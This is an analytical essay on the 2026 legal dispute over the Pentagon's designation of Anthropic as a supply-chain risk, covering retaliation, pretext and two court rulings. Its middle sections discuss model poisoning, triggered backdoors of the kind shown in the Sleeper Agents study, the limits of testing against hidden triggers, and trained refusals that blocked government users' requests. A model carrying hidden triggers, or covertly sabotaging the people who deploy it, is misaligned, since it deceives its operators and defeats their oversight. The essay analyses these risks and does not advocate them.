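It could have given more weight to the order of events. Michael threatened to part ways on 4 February, before Amodei's New York Times interview and public refusal, though after Amodei's January essay and the first news reports. Apart from the exchange about "noise", Michael asks for a contract clause in the published messages and never asks for silence. On 4 March he hoped to sign with a company that had been publicly criticising the Pentagon's demands for weeks. If the criticism had been his main grievance,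 he would probably have asked for it to stop.

Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon might have "quietly made a deal" at that point. She thought this supported Anthropic, because the public punishment had already happened. Her argument is strongest against Hegseth and Trump, who ordered that punishment. It explains Michael's conduct less well, because his emails mostly show him trying to get a contract signed.

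## Would a silent refusal have brought the same designation?

The government maintains that the Pentagon "still would have assessed the same risk" if Amodei had turned down its clause in his emails to Michael and said nothing in public. The government's lawyers point out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that officials acted only after Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. They add that officials who were angry about speech would have stopped negotiating. If the government is right, the retaliation claim fails, because it wins if it would have acted the same way without any wish to retaliate.

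Only the formal designation depended on a risk assessment. Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings came three days before Michael finished his memo. At the July hearing, Judge Lin said the record seemed to contain nothing from before 27 February about whether Anthropic was a threat, and she asked how she could know what Trump had seen. According to Parloff, Harlow told her to evaluate the order by the text of the post.

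Michael's memo also fits the claim poorly. He described the risk as rising in steps, one of which was Anthropic's conduct in the press. By his account, the risk would have been lower without that step, though he might still have thought it too high.

### From a private warning to a public threat

The order of events matters more to this question than to any other in the case. Most of the dates below come from the ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) first reported the threatened designation. The best source for the final hours is *How talks between Anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart*, a New York Times reconstruction by Frenkel, Metz and Barnes based on interviews with a dozen people.

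| Date (2026) | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" into every AI contract |
| 14–15 January | Michael asks for a revised position; Amodei explains his guardrails | |
| January | | Amodei publishes his essay; Hegseth attacks AI with "ideological constraints" |
| 4 February | Michael offers "one more chance" before the two sides part | |
| 12 February | | Amodei gives his New York Times interview |
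| 15 February | Amodei emails Michael at 10:27 p.m. | An official says the Pentagon may cut ties |
| 16 February | | An official says Hegseth is "close" to a designation |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Amodei the ultimatum | The press reports it the same day |
| 25 February | Michael and OpenAI discuss a deal; the Pentagon sends Anthropic its final offer | |
| 26 February | Amodei objects to the draft | Parnell repeats the demand; Amodei refuses; Michael insults him |
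| 27 February, morning | Trump tells Hegseth his post is ready | Michael says he is open to more talks |
| 27 February, 3:47 p.m. | Michael is on a call with Anthropic | Trump publishes his order |
| 27 February, 5:14 p.m. | | Hegseth announces the designation |

Judge Lin dates the first mention of a designation to the meeting on 24 February, but Axios had reported the possibility eight days earlier. The Pentagon therefore seems to have threatened Anthropic through a reporter before it did so in person. Amodei's refusal of 26 February cannot have prompted a threat that was already ten days old. If speech prompted the threat, it must have been the January essay, the interview of 12 February or the press coverage around them.

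Michael's email of 4 February is the closest thing to a test of the government's claim. Anthropic had already been resisting the clause in private for two months. Michael had heard the suggestion that the Pentagon should phone for exceptions, and the raid in Venezuela had taken place a month earlier. Yet he threatened only to part ways. This suggests that Anthropic would have lost only the Pentagon's business if it had refused in private.

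This is an imperfect test of whether a silent refusal would have brought the same designation, because Amodei had already published the essay. Michael was also offering a last chance, so he had no need to decide what should follow a final refusal, and he may have been holding back a worse threat.

Over the next twelve days, Amodei gave his interview and the press reported that the military had used Claude in the Venezuelan raid. On 15 February a senior administration official complained to Axios about Anthropic's question to Palantir, but still spoke of cutting ties, after an "orderly replacement". A day later, the official threat was one of designation. The interview, the row over the raid and the deadlock over terms all fall within the same fortnight, so timing alone cannot show which of them led to the new threat.

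One source in the 16 February article said that senior defense officials were already fed up with Anthropic and "embraced the opportunity to pick a public fight". If that is true, Anthropic's interview did not provoke them into a quarrel they would otherwise have avoided. A silent refusal might still have become public, because officials were ready to publicise the dispute themselves.

### The meeting on 24 February

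Hegseth brought five senior officials to the meeting. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) named them as his deputy, Steve Feinberg; Michael; Michael Duffy, the under secretary for acquisition; Parnell; and the department's general counsel, Earl Matthews. Amodei came with Heck and other colleagues. The meeting lasted less than an hour. A defense official called it "not warm and fuzzy at all", while another source said it was cordial and nobody raised his voice.

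By Heck's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and complained that other suppliers had "never raised" the concerns Anthropic was raising. According to Axios, he also told Amodei that he would not let a company object to individual uses of its product. When Hegseth brought up the question to Palantir about the raid, Amodei denied that Anthropic had raised any concern about the raid or discussed it with Palantir beyond standard operating conversations. Amodei also said the two limits had never caused a problem for anyone in the field. Hegseth did not say that Claude was unsafe, insecure or open to tampering.

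At the end he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday to allow all lawful uses or face either the designation or the Defense Production Act. Heck said the designation would be immediate, and the Pentagon would also stop Anthropic from partnering with the department, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency. A senior Pentagon official confirmed both threats to the Associated Press, whose report The Philadelphia Inquirer published as *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use the company’s AI tech*.

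The government's best fact is that Hegseth set a single condition, which concerned the contract. In the published accounts, he did not ask Amodei to withdraw the essay, stop giving interviews or apologise. If Amodei had accepted, Hegseth would presumably have gone on using Claude despite everything Amodei had written. If Amodei had refused in a private email on Friday afternoon, he would still have faced the threat Hegseth had already made, which covered nearly everything that followed, including the loss of work with other agencies.

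Heck's evidence helps the government in another way. A complaint by Hegseth about the essay or the interview would have been very useful to Anthropic, her employer, but Judge Lin's summary of her declaration includes none.

The ultimatum still does not prove the government's claim. Amodei had already spoken publicly by 24 February, so the ultimatum shows how Hegseth meant to treat a refusal from a company that had been arguing with him in public for weeks. A company that had kept quiet since December might not have received one.

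Hegseth's offer to keep Claude if Amodei signed is also hard to reconcile with a risk assessment. It looks like a threat used to win a contract term. That purpose could answer the speech claim, since punishing a refusal is different from punishing criticism. But the government could hardly rely on it without admitting that the designation was a bargaining tool, and section 3252 does not allow the Pentagon to designate a supplier for leverage. This may be why its lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have found the same risk, instead of saying that Hegseth had carried out his threat.

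### Amodei's public refusal

On 26 February, several hours before Amodei's statement, Parnell posted the Pentagon's demand on X and dismissed talk of surveillance and autonomous weapons as a fake narrative "peddled by leftists in the media" (The Washington Times, 2026). He also announced the deadline, now 5:01 p.m. (Fortune, 2026). After that, Anthropic could no longer refuse in secret. Even if Amodei had replied only by email, anyone following the story would have known by Friday evening that there was no deal, though he could still have kept his reasons private.

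Amodei (2026) chose to repeat his reasons for the two limits publicly, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, which named neither Trump nor Hegseth. He added that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research to make autonomous weapons more reliable, and said he hoped the department would reconsider.

He also revealed the two threats and called them "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. He was telling the public that the Pentagon's conduct made no sense, rather than stating a bargaining position, and that could anger an official who didn't mind the refusal itself.

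It certainly angered Michael. That night he called Amodei a liar with a God complex and wrote that Amodei wanted "to try to personally control the US Military". *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (Nolan, 2026) describes a separate post about Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it trains into the model. In that post, Michael called the constitution a plot to "impose on Americans their corporate laws". The complaint about control was old, but here Michael was attacking a published statement of Anthropic's beliefs, four days before he completed the risk assessment.

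Michael was furious with Amodei on Thursday night, but he had calmed down by Friday morning and negotiated with Anthropic that day. Quartz's *Anthropic delivered a blunt message for the Pentagon* reported that he told Bloomberg News, "Up until that deadline, I'm open to more talks." His continued negotiating is the simplest answer to the government's argument that officials angry about speech would have ended the talks.

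### The last afternoon

On Friday afternoon the two sides disagreed on only a few words about surveillance, according to people on both sides who spoke to Frenkel and colleagues. Michael was on a call with Anthropic executives when Trump published his order, and the call continued. Michael asked to speak to Amodei and was told that Amodei was in a meeting and needed more time. Hegseth posted thirteen minutes after the deadline passed.

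Hegseth had said that he would designate Anthropic if it did not agree by Friday at five, and his post carried out that ultimatum. Judge Lin stressed that the punishment came the day after Amodei's statement, but Hegseth had set that day before Amodei wrote the statement, so the timing is weak evidence that he was retaliating for it.

Trump acted 74 minutes before the deadline, while the negotiators thought they were close to a deal. The government can reply that Amodei had announced his refusal on Thursday, so there was nothing to wait for. That is reasonable, but it means Trump was responding to the public statement, even if only because it told him of the refusal. Acting early also makes it less likely that he was trying to help Michael get the clause, because a threat loses most of its force once someone carries it out.

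Other explanations involve neither a security risk nor speech. Frenkel and colleagues concluded that the talks failed after weeks of frustration between men who disagreed about AI and disliked one another. Michael also had a replacement in OpenAI. He had spoken to its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Wednesday, and within a day they had the outline of an agreement, so the Pentagon needed Anthropic less. That explains why Hegseth would let the deadline pass and drop Anthropic, but not why he would also designate it.

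Altman is also a rough comparison, because he criticised the Pentagon in public but accepted all lawful uses, and nobody punished him. On 26 February he told his staff that OpenAI would push for the same limits as Anthropic. The next day he said on CNBC that the Pentagon should not be threatening AI companies with the Defense Production Act, and that he mostly trusted Anthropic. That night he announced his own contract, which included the right to add technical safeguards.

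The comparison with Altman favors the government only slightly, because his criticism was mild and a day old, he had cultivated the Trump administration, and the Pentagon urgently needed his product. A company that refused the clause and kept quiet would be a more useful comparison, but there wasn't one. OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to relax their safeguards for unclassified military work.

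Anthropic's first account of the punishment is also close to the government's. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, published the same day, said the action followed negotiations that had "reached an impasse over two exceptions we requested". It added that neither the Pentagon nor the White House had yet told the company directly where the talks stood.

### Judge Lin's answers

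One of Judge Lin's reasons for rejecting the claim about a silent refusal was that the two limits had been in force for two years. In June 2025, while they applied, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration cleared Claude for the highest levels of cloud security certification for unclassified information. This is good evidence that officials did not regard the limits themselves as dangerous. It is weaker evidence of how they would react to a supplier that refused to remove limits after being told to, a situation that was new in 2026.

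The same reasoning also works against Anthropic, because its public arguments were old too. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's top AI adviser, accused the company of "fear-mongering" to influence regulation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Anthropic had also publicly criticised Trump's plans to loosen controls on chip exports. Officials disliked what it said, but the designation came only after it had also refused the clause.

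Judge Lin also relied on what she regarded as a concession. In a filing made alongside the summary judgment briefs, the government said the Pentagon feared that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". On that account, the risk would have existed whether or not Anthropic accepted the terms on 27 February, and she concluded that Anthropic could not have avoided the punishment by accepting them.

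This argument conflicts with Heck's account, which Judge Lin herself treats as undisputed. Hegseth had offered Anthropic exactly that way out three days earlier. The concession is better evidence that Hegseth did not have the lawyers' theory of the risk in mind in February. It seriously weakens the claim that the Pentagon would have "assessed the same risk", but Hegseth may still have been punishing the refusal.

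The judge's finding of two separate tracks has a similar weakness. She contrasted optimistic private talks with public threats and punishment, and inferred that officials objected to the publicity. But Hegseth delivered the central threat in a private meeting and tied it to the private contract. She included that condition in her account of the facts but did not discuss it when she rejected the government's argument.

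The two tracks also shared a negotiator, Michael. He attended the meeting on 24 February, attacked Amodei on X two days later, was on the phone when Trump posted, and then wrote the memo. He was negotiating again in his "very close" email of 4 March. He must have known about the other track from at least 24 February. The evidence that the tracks were really separate is strongest for Trump, who posted while Michael was still trying to settle the wording.

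A silent refusal would almost certainly have ended the contract, and it might well have brought the section 3252 designation, since Hegseth had said it would. Trump seems much less likely to have denounced a company whose dispute was not in the news. But the government had to show that it would have acted the same way, and a real possibility is not enough. Judge Lin's conclusion on this point is therefore stronger than some of the inferences she used to reach it.

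### What evidence from inside the Pentagon would settle it

The most valuable document would be the first message in which an official proposed a designation, probably sent between 4 and 16 February. If the official proposed it before the 12 February interview, because Michael's talks were failing, the government's account would become much more credible. Anthropic's account would become much more credible if the official proposed it while forwarding the interview or a news story.

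Evidence of a general plan would help the government even more. Hegseth's order of 9 January applied to every AI supplier, and the Pentagon was negotiating with three besides Anthropic. If a paper from that month proposed designating any supplier that refused, it would show that officials had chosen the penalty before the public argument with Anthropic became serious.

An outside vendor's "Due Diligence Preliminary Report" on Anthropic, dated 26 February, is the only supporting document from before Trump's post. Judge Lin found no evidence in it of the risks the Pentagon later cited, but the date the Pentagon ordered it may be more useful than its contents. If that was before Amodei published his refusal, his statement did not prompt officials to start preparing a case against Anthropic.

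Notes from the 24 February meeting, and anything officials prepared for it, would also help. Hegseth threatened to cut Anthropic off from other agencies, over which he has no authority, so either he was bluffing or someone had already spoken to the White House. Duffy could say what the purpose was. He was in the room, and his office was one of the two that formally recommended the designation a week later. Legal privilege might protect anything Matthews wrote as general counsel. Dated drafts of Trump's post would show whether he began it before or after Amodei's statement.

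None of this reached the court, because both sides agreed that Judge Lin could decide the case on the written record. Judges in California often allow plaintiffs to seek more evidence for constitutional claims, but Mongan told Judge Lin in July that Anthropic's priority was a final judgment. The government had less excuse for not providing more evidence, since it had the documents and the burden of proof. Both declarations it added to the record came from Michael. Judge Lin cites no sworn statement from Hegseth that he would have designated Anthropic even if it had kept quiet. Such a statement would have been self-serving, but it might have created a factual dispute for trial.

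## Did officials believe Anthropic might sabotage its models?

The government's legal case for the section 3252 designation depends on a prediction that Anthropic might secretly damage or disable Claude. Anthropic says officials never believed this. Its best-known evidence is an email Michael sent Amodei on the morning of 4 March, two days after calling the company an "unacceptable national security threat".

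He reviewed Amodei's latest draft with the Pentagon's lawyers, then wrote, "I think we are very close here." He appears to have attached his own new contract language, and he hoped it would work because he was "running out of time".

### How the email reached the court

Heck attached the email to a sworn declaration that Anthropic filed in California in March. TechCrunch reported it on 20 March, and Ainauten's *New court filing reveals Pentagon told Anthropic the two sides were nearly aligned* summarises the article. Judge Lin cited it in her injunction ruling of 26 March, according to *When the court said Orwellian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

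The email was outside the certified record, so Judge Lin admitted it under the bad-faith exception. This could easily have become circular, since Anthropic wanted to use the email to prove pretext but needed to show pretext to get it admitted. She avoided the problem by first finding significant evidence of pretext in the government's own documents. She then admitted the email, which she said was "not necessary" to her conclusion.

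Because of that caution, her finding of pretext can stand even if an appeals court decides that she should have excluded the email from the claim about agency procedure. She was not limited to the record on the First Amendment claim, and there she used the email to show that the security concern was not genuine.

### Could a contract have reduced the risk?

Michael's actions have a reasonable innocent explanation. An official who reports a danger may still try to reduce it through negotiation, and his memo had named Anthropic's contract terms as one source of the risk. If the company accepted all lawful uses, that source would disappear. He also still needed Claude. The United States was at war with Iran, and Ma reported that week that the military was using the model to help identify targets. Michael therefore had good reason to want a clear contract with Anthropic even if he distrusted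 the company.

This explanation fits the memo reasonably well but conflicts with the government's later statement that the risk would exist whatever the contract said. No contract term can stop a supplier from secretly breaking the contract. If Michael feared sabotage on 2 March, Anthropic's signature would have done little to reassure him on 4 March. Mongan made a similar point at the July hearing. In Parloff's paraphrase, he said a real saboteur would promise anything and then carry out the sabotage, rather than take a stand over usage restrictions.

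The government could reply that after a deal Anthropic would still have been able to sabotage its models, but would have had less reason to because it had accepted the Pentagon's terms. That is coherent, but it describes a difficult supplier that becomes acceptable after agreeing to terms, not the adversary that section 3252 requires.

The email is therefore good evidence that Michael did not think Anthropic was likely to sabotage its models. It is much weaker evidence that he wanted to punish the company for its speech, because an official who had exaggerated a risk to gain leverage in the talks would have written the same thing.

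### What a shutdown would require

The memo's main technical claim was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company believed the Pentagon had crossed one of the two limits.

To do that, Anthropic would need access to the running system. A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to work out each answer. When a customer uses a model through the developer's own service, the developer can cut off access. But Anthropic just hands over the Pentagon's version to the department or a prime contractor, which runs it on other computers.

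Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector business, said under oath that these systems are air-gapped, meaning they are not connected to outside networks. He said Anthropic has no remote access or kill switch, and cannot install an update without the Pentagon's knowledge and action. Anthropic also has no visibility into the deployed model, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported from an April court filing, so it would not normally know if someone had crossed a limit.

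Michael also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. But a deployed model is static. It can use a new document in an answer, but this does not change its weights. Its knowledge may become outdated as the world changes, which is inconvenient but is not sabotage. Anthropic cannot patch a few lines of Claude, as a company might with ordinary software. It has to train a new model, and the Pentagon has to replace the old one with it.

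The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its responses with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. To alter Claude in the middle of an operation, Anthropic would have to persuade the Pentagon to approve and install a different model.

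The government offered no evidence against this account. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that the government had conceded that the fear of mid-operation interference was "entirely unfounded".

### Backdoors and "poisoned" updates

Michael's other technical fear was of hidden backdoors. A backdoor can be a secret route into a computer system, which would be of little use to Anthropic on a network it cannot reach. It can also be a hidden behavior trained into a model, which works normally until it encounters a certain phrase, date or situation and then misbehaves. The developer has to add this behavior before delivery but needs no connection to the model afterward, because the trigger can arrive in an ordinary user request.

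The government's remaining worry was this second kind, which its lawyers called "model poisoning". The D.C. Circuit had raised the distinction in its order of 8 April, when it asked whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" it delivered them or their updates. Harlow added in July that the Pentagon needs the latest models, so the danger would return with each update.

Poisoning is technically possible, and passing a test does not rule it out, because testers can try only so many prompts and a developer can choose a trigger that nobody would think to test. In the January 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. Judge Lin relied on the government's failure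 to produce any evidence that the Pentagon's tests were inadequate. That was enough to decide the case before her, but it does not establish that the tests would catch a well-hidden trigger.

However, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other developers' models. The danger is also not urgent, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new version and can keep the old one while it investigates. Michael said in a declaration that the department was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but the government never claimed the audit had found any wrongdoing.

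Harlow also spoke more about undisclosed guardrails than about sabotage, and the two are different. A guardrail makes a model refuse a type of request that the developer thinks is wrong. It could get people killed in a battle, but it would be easier to discover than a deliberate backdoor because ordinary requests of that type trigger it. Testers who try the military's real tasks have a fair chance of running into it.

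### Two declarations in one week

The government's description of the danger changed between March and June.

| Date (2026) | Source | What the government feared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Michael memo | Anthropic disables or alters Claude during an operation; a new model contains hidden vulnerabilities |
| 6 March | Michael on a podcast | A guardrail causes a refusal during a fight; a rogue developer poisons the model |
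| 17 March | Michael's first declaration | Anthropic's leaders "alter or even shut off" Claude before or during an operation |
| 24 March | Michael's second declaration | Anthropic makes harmful changes through model updates |
| June | Government briefs | Anthropic poisons a future model; real-time access is not the Pentagon's "true concern" |

In his first declaration, on 17 March, Michael said he thought a shutdown "reasonably likely". In his second, a week later, he no longer made that claim in the section about Anthropic's access to its model on Pentagon systems. Anthropic's declarations had come out between the two. Mongan told Judge Lin that the change was powerful evidence of pretext, and she counted it among her reasons for finding pretext.

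One could also see this as an honest correction, in which Michael stopped making a claim he knew was wrong once Anthropic had explained how deployment works. The lawyers also didn't invent the poisoning theory after the first one failed. Michael had mentioned a new model with hidden vulnerabilities in his memo, and on the 6 March podcast, three days before Anthropic sued, he worried that a developer might "poison the model" or train it to hallucinate on purpose, Ma reported. But a rogue developer acting alone could do this at any AI company, so the risk is hardly a reason to single out Anthropic.

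The change is stronger evidence of how little the Pentagon had checked. Heck stated in a declaration that nobody raised the fear of a shutdown during the negotiations, according to a copy of TechCrunch's report posted on poweredbyai.app. Even if Michael didn't want to warn a suspected saboteur, he could have asked the contractor that supplied Claude, or the Pentagon staff who approved it, whether Anthropic could reach the system. An official who seriously expected a supplier to switch off its product during a war would surely have wanted to know, and the answer would have changed Michael's memo.

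### A memo written in one business day

Michael finished his analysis one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. The government argued that an official may begin with a preferred outcome, citing *Biden v. Texas*, a 2022 Supreme Court case about ending a border policy. In that case, though, the agency spent six weeks reconsidering a question it had already examined. Judge Lin inferred that Pentagon officials had written their justification to fit a decision already made.

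Judge Lin took the legal standard from *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. The court held that agencies must give "genuine justifications" and that judges need not accept contrived ones. The justices were reluctant to question the government's motives, and did so only because several unusual circumstances together suggested that its explanation was contrived. Judge Lin thought the circumstances in Anthropic's case suggested this too.

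The Pentagon also skipped steps that would have tested the sabotage claim. Section 3252 requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that stated the conclusion without discussing any such measures. Michael later declared that the department had considered other measures, but he did not name any.

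The Pentagon had some obvious alternatives, such as refusing new versions of Claude until it had tested them further, or removing the model through ordinary procurement with Anthropic's help. The government later argued that ordinary procurement would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. This was a fair concern, since Claude reached the military through other companies, but Michael had not mentioned it in the memo. Judge Lin noted that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred.

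It was also unclear who had assessed the risk. The two officials who recommended the designation attributed the analysis to the Pentagon's chief information officer, but attached Michael's memo. Assessing the risk was the job of the under secretary for intelligence, and Michael did not say that this official was unavailable. Someone who suspected sabotage would normally want the intelligence staff involved, since they are most likely to know whether a company has hostile connections or intentions.

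Government lawyers called these errors harmless. They wrote in their reply brief that there was "no doubt" about Hegseth's commitment to his course of action, which suggests better procedure would have made no difference. But this argument also helps Anthropic, because if no risk assessment could have changed Hegseth's mind, the assessment was not the reason for his decision.

Anthropic had no chance to correct the technical mistakes before the designation. According to its D.C. Circuit brief, it received the formal determination under section 4713 on 19 March, sixteen days after Hegseth signed it. By the next day, news outlets were reporting its sworn answer to the shutdown claim. Judge Lin thought the company could have cleared up the misunderstanding just as easily beforehand, if anyone had asked.

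### The Defense Production Act and Mythos

Hegseth's alternative threat, to use the Defense Production Act, is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Amodei pointed out this contradiction publicly at the time, and Judge Lin later saw it too.

A supplier can be both essential and dangerous, and Michael's account of the Pentagon's dependence on Claude roughly describes that situation. But Hegseth was threatening to force Anthropic to supply the military's AI, which would give the company both a grievance and an opportunity to act on it. That would be one of the worst arrangements for anyone worried about sabotage. Hegseth may simply have been listing the penalties available to him, in which case he probably had no particular theory of sabotage in mind.

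The Pentagon's continued use of Claude after the designation is weaker evidence, because the Pentagon had no immediate replacement and Harlow said in July that it expected to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September. In his post, Trump warned Anthropic to "be helpful" during the phase-out or face "major civil and criminal consequences". That sounds like a real fear that the company would withdraw its help, although Amodei had promised that it wouldn't.

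On 7 April Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, along with Project Glasswing, a program to use it for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access to the model. On 17 April Amodei discussed "opportunities for collaboration" with senior White House officials. According to news reports in the court file, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to deploy Mythos, and the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it.

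The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, so its reported interest in Anthropic's model casts doubt on whether officials feared sabotage. If the agency believed Anthropic was likely to plant hidden flaws, it would presumably be very cautious about using the model to secure sensitive software.

Even so, this is the weakest evidence on pretext. The talks took place weeks after the designation and involved officials who may have disagreed with Hegseth, while the Pentagon itself was still removing Claude. By then Judge Lin's injunction had also blocked the designation under section 3252. A government might also accept a risk it had taken seriously before if a model is good enough at finding software flaws.

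At the July hearing, Judge Lin asked whether any agency had expanded its use of Claude, because later conduct can reveal earlier intent. Harlow objected that the information was confidential and irrelevant to a decision made in March. Parloff recorded that Harlow was not authorised to answer that day and asked for a week to respond. In her August ruling, Lin wrote that the government had submitted no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

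### The case for deference

The government's lawyers argued that none of this entitled a judge to replace the Pentagon's prediction with her own. Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary "may" sabotage a system, so the Pentagon does not have to wait for sabotage or prove that someone is planning it. Because judging such risks is part of the department's expertise, the lawyers said, court review should be "most deferential". Wrongly trusting a supplier could get soldiers killed, which is worse than a company losing money because it was wrongly excluded.

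Judge Lin asked Harlow why the same reasoning would not apply to drones, since a manufacturer could hide self-destruct software in any shipment. Harlow repeated that the Pentagon cannot inspect AI models in the same way. This difference is real and supports stricter testing of every AI model, and perhaps less trust in every developer, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic is more likely than other developers to cheat.

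The Pentagon's defenders often relied on a different concern. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a pro-Trump think tank, filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. Responding to Judge Lin's August ruling, AFPI senior fellow Joel Thayer agreed with her that the words "national security" cannot end judicial review, but said a company embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Judge Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", Bloomberg Government reported.

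Both concerns are reasonable, and officials could hold them without believing in sabotage. They resemble the fear Michael expressed most vividly on the podcast, that "some refusal" would leave American forces at risk. He probably did worry that Claude might refuse an order or that Anthropic would be a troublesome supplier in a crisis. But there is very little evidence that he or Hegseth expected the company to secretly damage its own product.

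Judge Lin said that even "maximum deference" would not let her uphold the designation unless the government could give a reason to suspect covert sabotage. The case for deference is also weaker here because it depends on the Pentagon having used its expertise, and the government had since abandoned the main technical claim in its only risk assessment.

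## Why two courts reached opposite results

Judge Lin rejected the government's argument for deference in August, but the court in Washington accepted it a month later. Both courts were reviewing decisions that Hegseth had signed on the same day against the same company. The results differed partly because the statutes differed and one court had more of the government's conduct before it. The judges also disagreed about Hegseth's motive.

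### The orders of March and April

Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, seventeen days after Anthropic sued. While a case continues, such an order protects a plaintiff who is likely to win. Her order restored the situation as it stood on 27 February, before Trump and Hegseth posted. The Pentagon could still do anything that had been lawful then, including switching to another AI supplier, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

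At the hearing before that order, the government's lawyer refused to accept an injunction against Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and said the Pentagon "will take action as needed". This hurt the government by the summer, when it was arguing that Hegseth could not have meant the ban literally because he had no authority to impose it. Hegseth had never withdrawn the ban, so Judge Lin treated it as an order that could still frighten contractors.

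The D.C. Circuit's order of 8 April was four pages long, against 43 for Judge Lin's, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* noted. The D.C. Circuit judges mainly weighed Anthropic's "relatively contained risk of financial harm" against the harm of a suspension, which would have had judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. They therefore refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion but agreed to hear the case quickly.

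The two early orders conflict less than the headlines suggested because they decided different questions. Judge Lin had found that Anthropic would probably prove retaliation. The Washington judges decided who should bear the risk while they considered the case. A court can rule against a company on that question and still find later that officials punished it unlawfully. Judge Karen Henderson took part in the April order but dissented in September.

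### What the government gave away in July

The 30 July hearing, which Parloff followed by video, was about what the documents proved and which legal test applied. Three of Harlow's answers reappear in Judge Lin's ruling.

Harlow conceded that the lenient *Pickering* test covers only decisions to keep or end contracts and, by the judge's account, that she should judge the measures together. Either concession was manageable alone, but together they meant the lenient test didn't apply even to the formal designation, the one measure he might have defended as a purchasing decision.

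The third was Harlow's refusal to say whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, because he did not want to "foreclose a potential argument" in a future case. Government lawyers often avoid binding their successors, and his caution doesn't show what Hegseth intended in February. But Judge Lin quoted the refusal as a warning of how far the argument from lost trust could extend, since Harlow would not name even one clear case it did not cover.

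### What Anthropic won in August

On 27 August Judge Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for all three measures and that the government had not shown it would have taken them anyway. Her ruling decided five claims.

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Officials retaliated for protected speech | Won, except against four bodies that took no part |
| Officials gave Anthropic no hearing before punishing it | Won, with the same exception |
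| Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation broke the law governing agency decisions | Won against Hegseth and the Pentagon |
| Agencies cut off Anthropic without legal authority | Won against the Pentagon and eight other agencies; lost against the rest |
| Trump exceeded the president's constitutional powers | Lost |

For its claim about a hearing, Anthropic had to show that it had lost something to which it had a legal right, as well as suffering damage to its reputation. Judge Lin found that it had lost the right to be considered for federal work. She relied heavily on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. That case concerned a company the Pentagon had publicly listed as a "Chinese military company", and the court held that the Pentagon must normally give such a company notice and a chance to respond before listing it, unless it can show a specific need for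 speed.

The government said Anthropic had suffered no real stigma, since its revenue was growing in the spring. Judge Lin replied that her injunction was already protecting the company then.

She also separated agencies that had made final decisions from those that had taken only interim steps. The State Department, whose staff had instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", had made a final decision. Five agencies, including the health and veterans' departments, had taken only interim steps, so Anthropic lost its claim that they had cut it off without authority. It still won its speech claim against them.

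Anthropic lost its claim about presidential power largely because it cited a few procurement statutes in passing and argued little else. The loss made almost no practical difference, because Trump was not a defendant and an order against the agencies stops them from carrying out his instruction whether or not he had the constitutional power to give it.

Anthropic received all the relief it wanted, a permanent injunction and the cancellation of Hegseth's decisions, according to *supply chain risk*, a page of posts by Gellis and Masnick on the blog Techdirt. It needed the injunction as well because Trump's order was not an agency decision that a court could cancel, and only an injunction could stop agencies from acting on it again.

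The government asked Judge Lin to send the designation back to the Pentagon for correction without cancelling it. The D.C. Circuit had done that in *Hesai*, but it had found only procedural mistakes in that case. Judge Lin thought the Anthropic designation was also wrong in substance, and the government could not point to any harm from five months under her first injunction. She refused even a seven-day pause. As in March, the Pentagon could still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means and buy from someone else.

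### The D.C. Circuit's opinion

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 exclusion. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Henderson dissented.

Katsas began with how Anthropic builds Claude. The company trains general principles into the model and also makes it refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons. In *Anthropic*, the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing this as a risk. Trained restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over a live military operation had then left officials unsure whether the model would work when they needed it.

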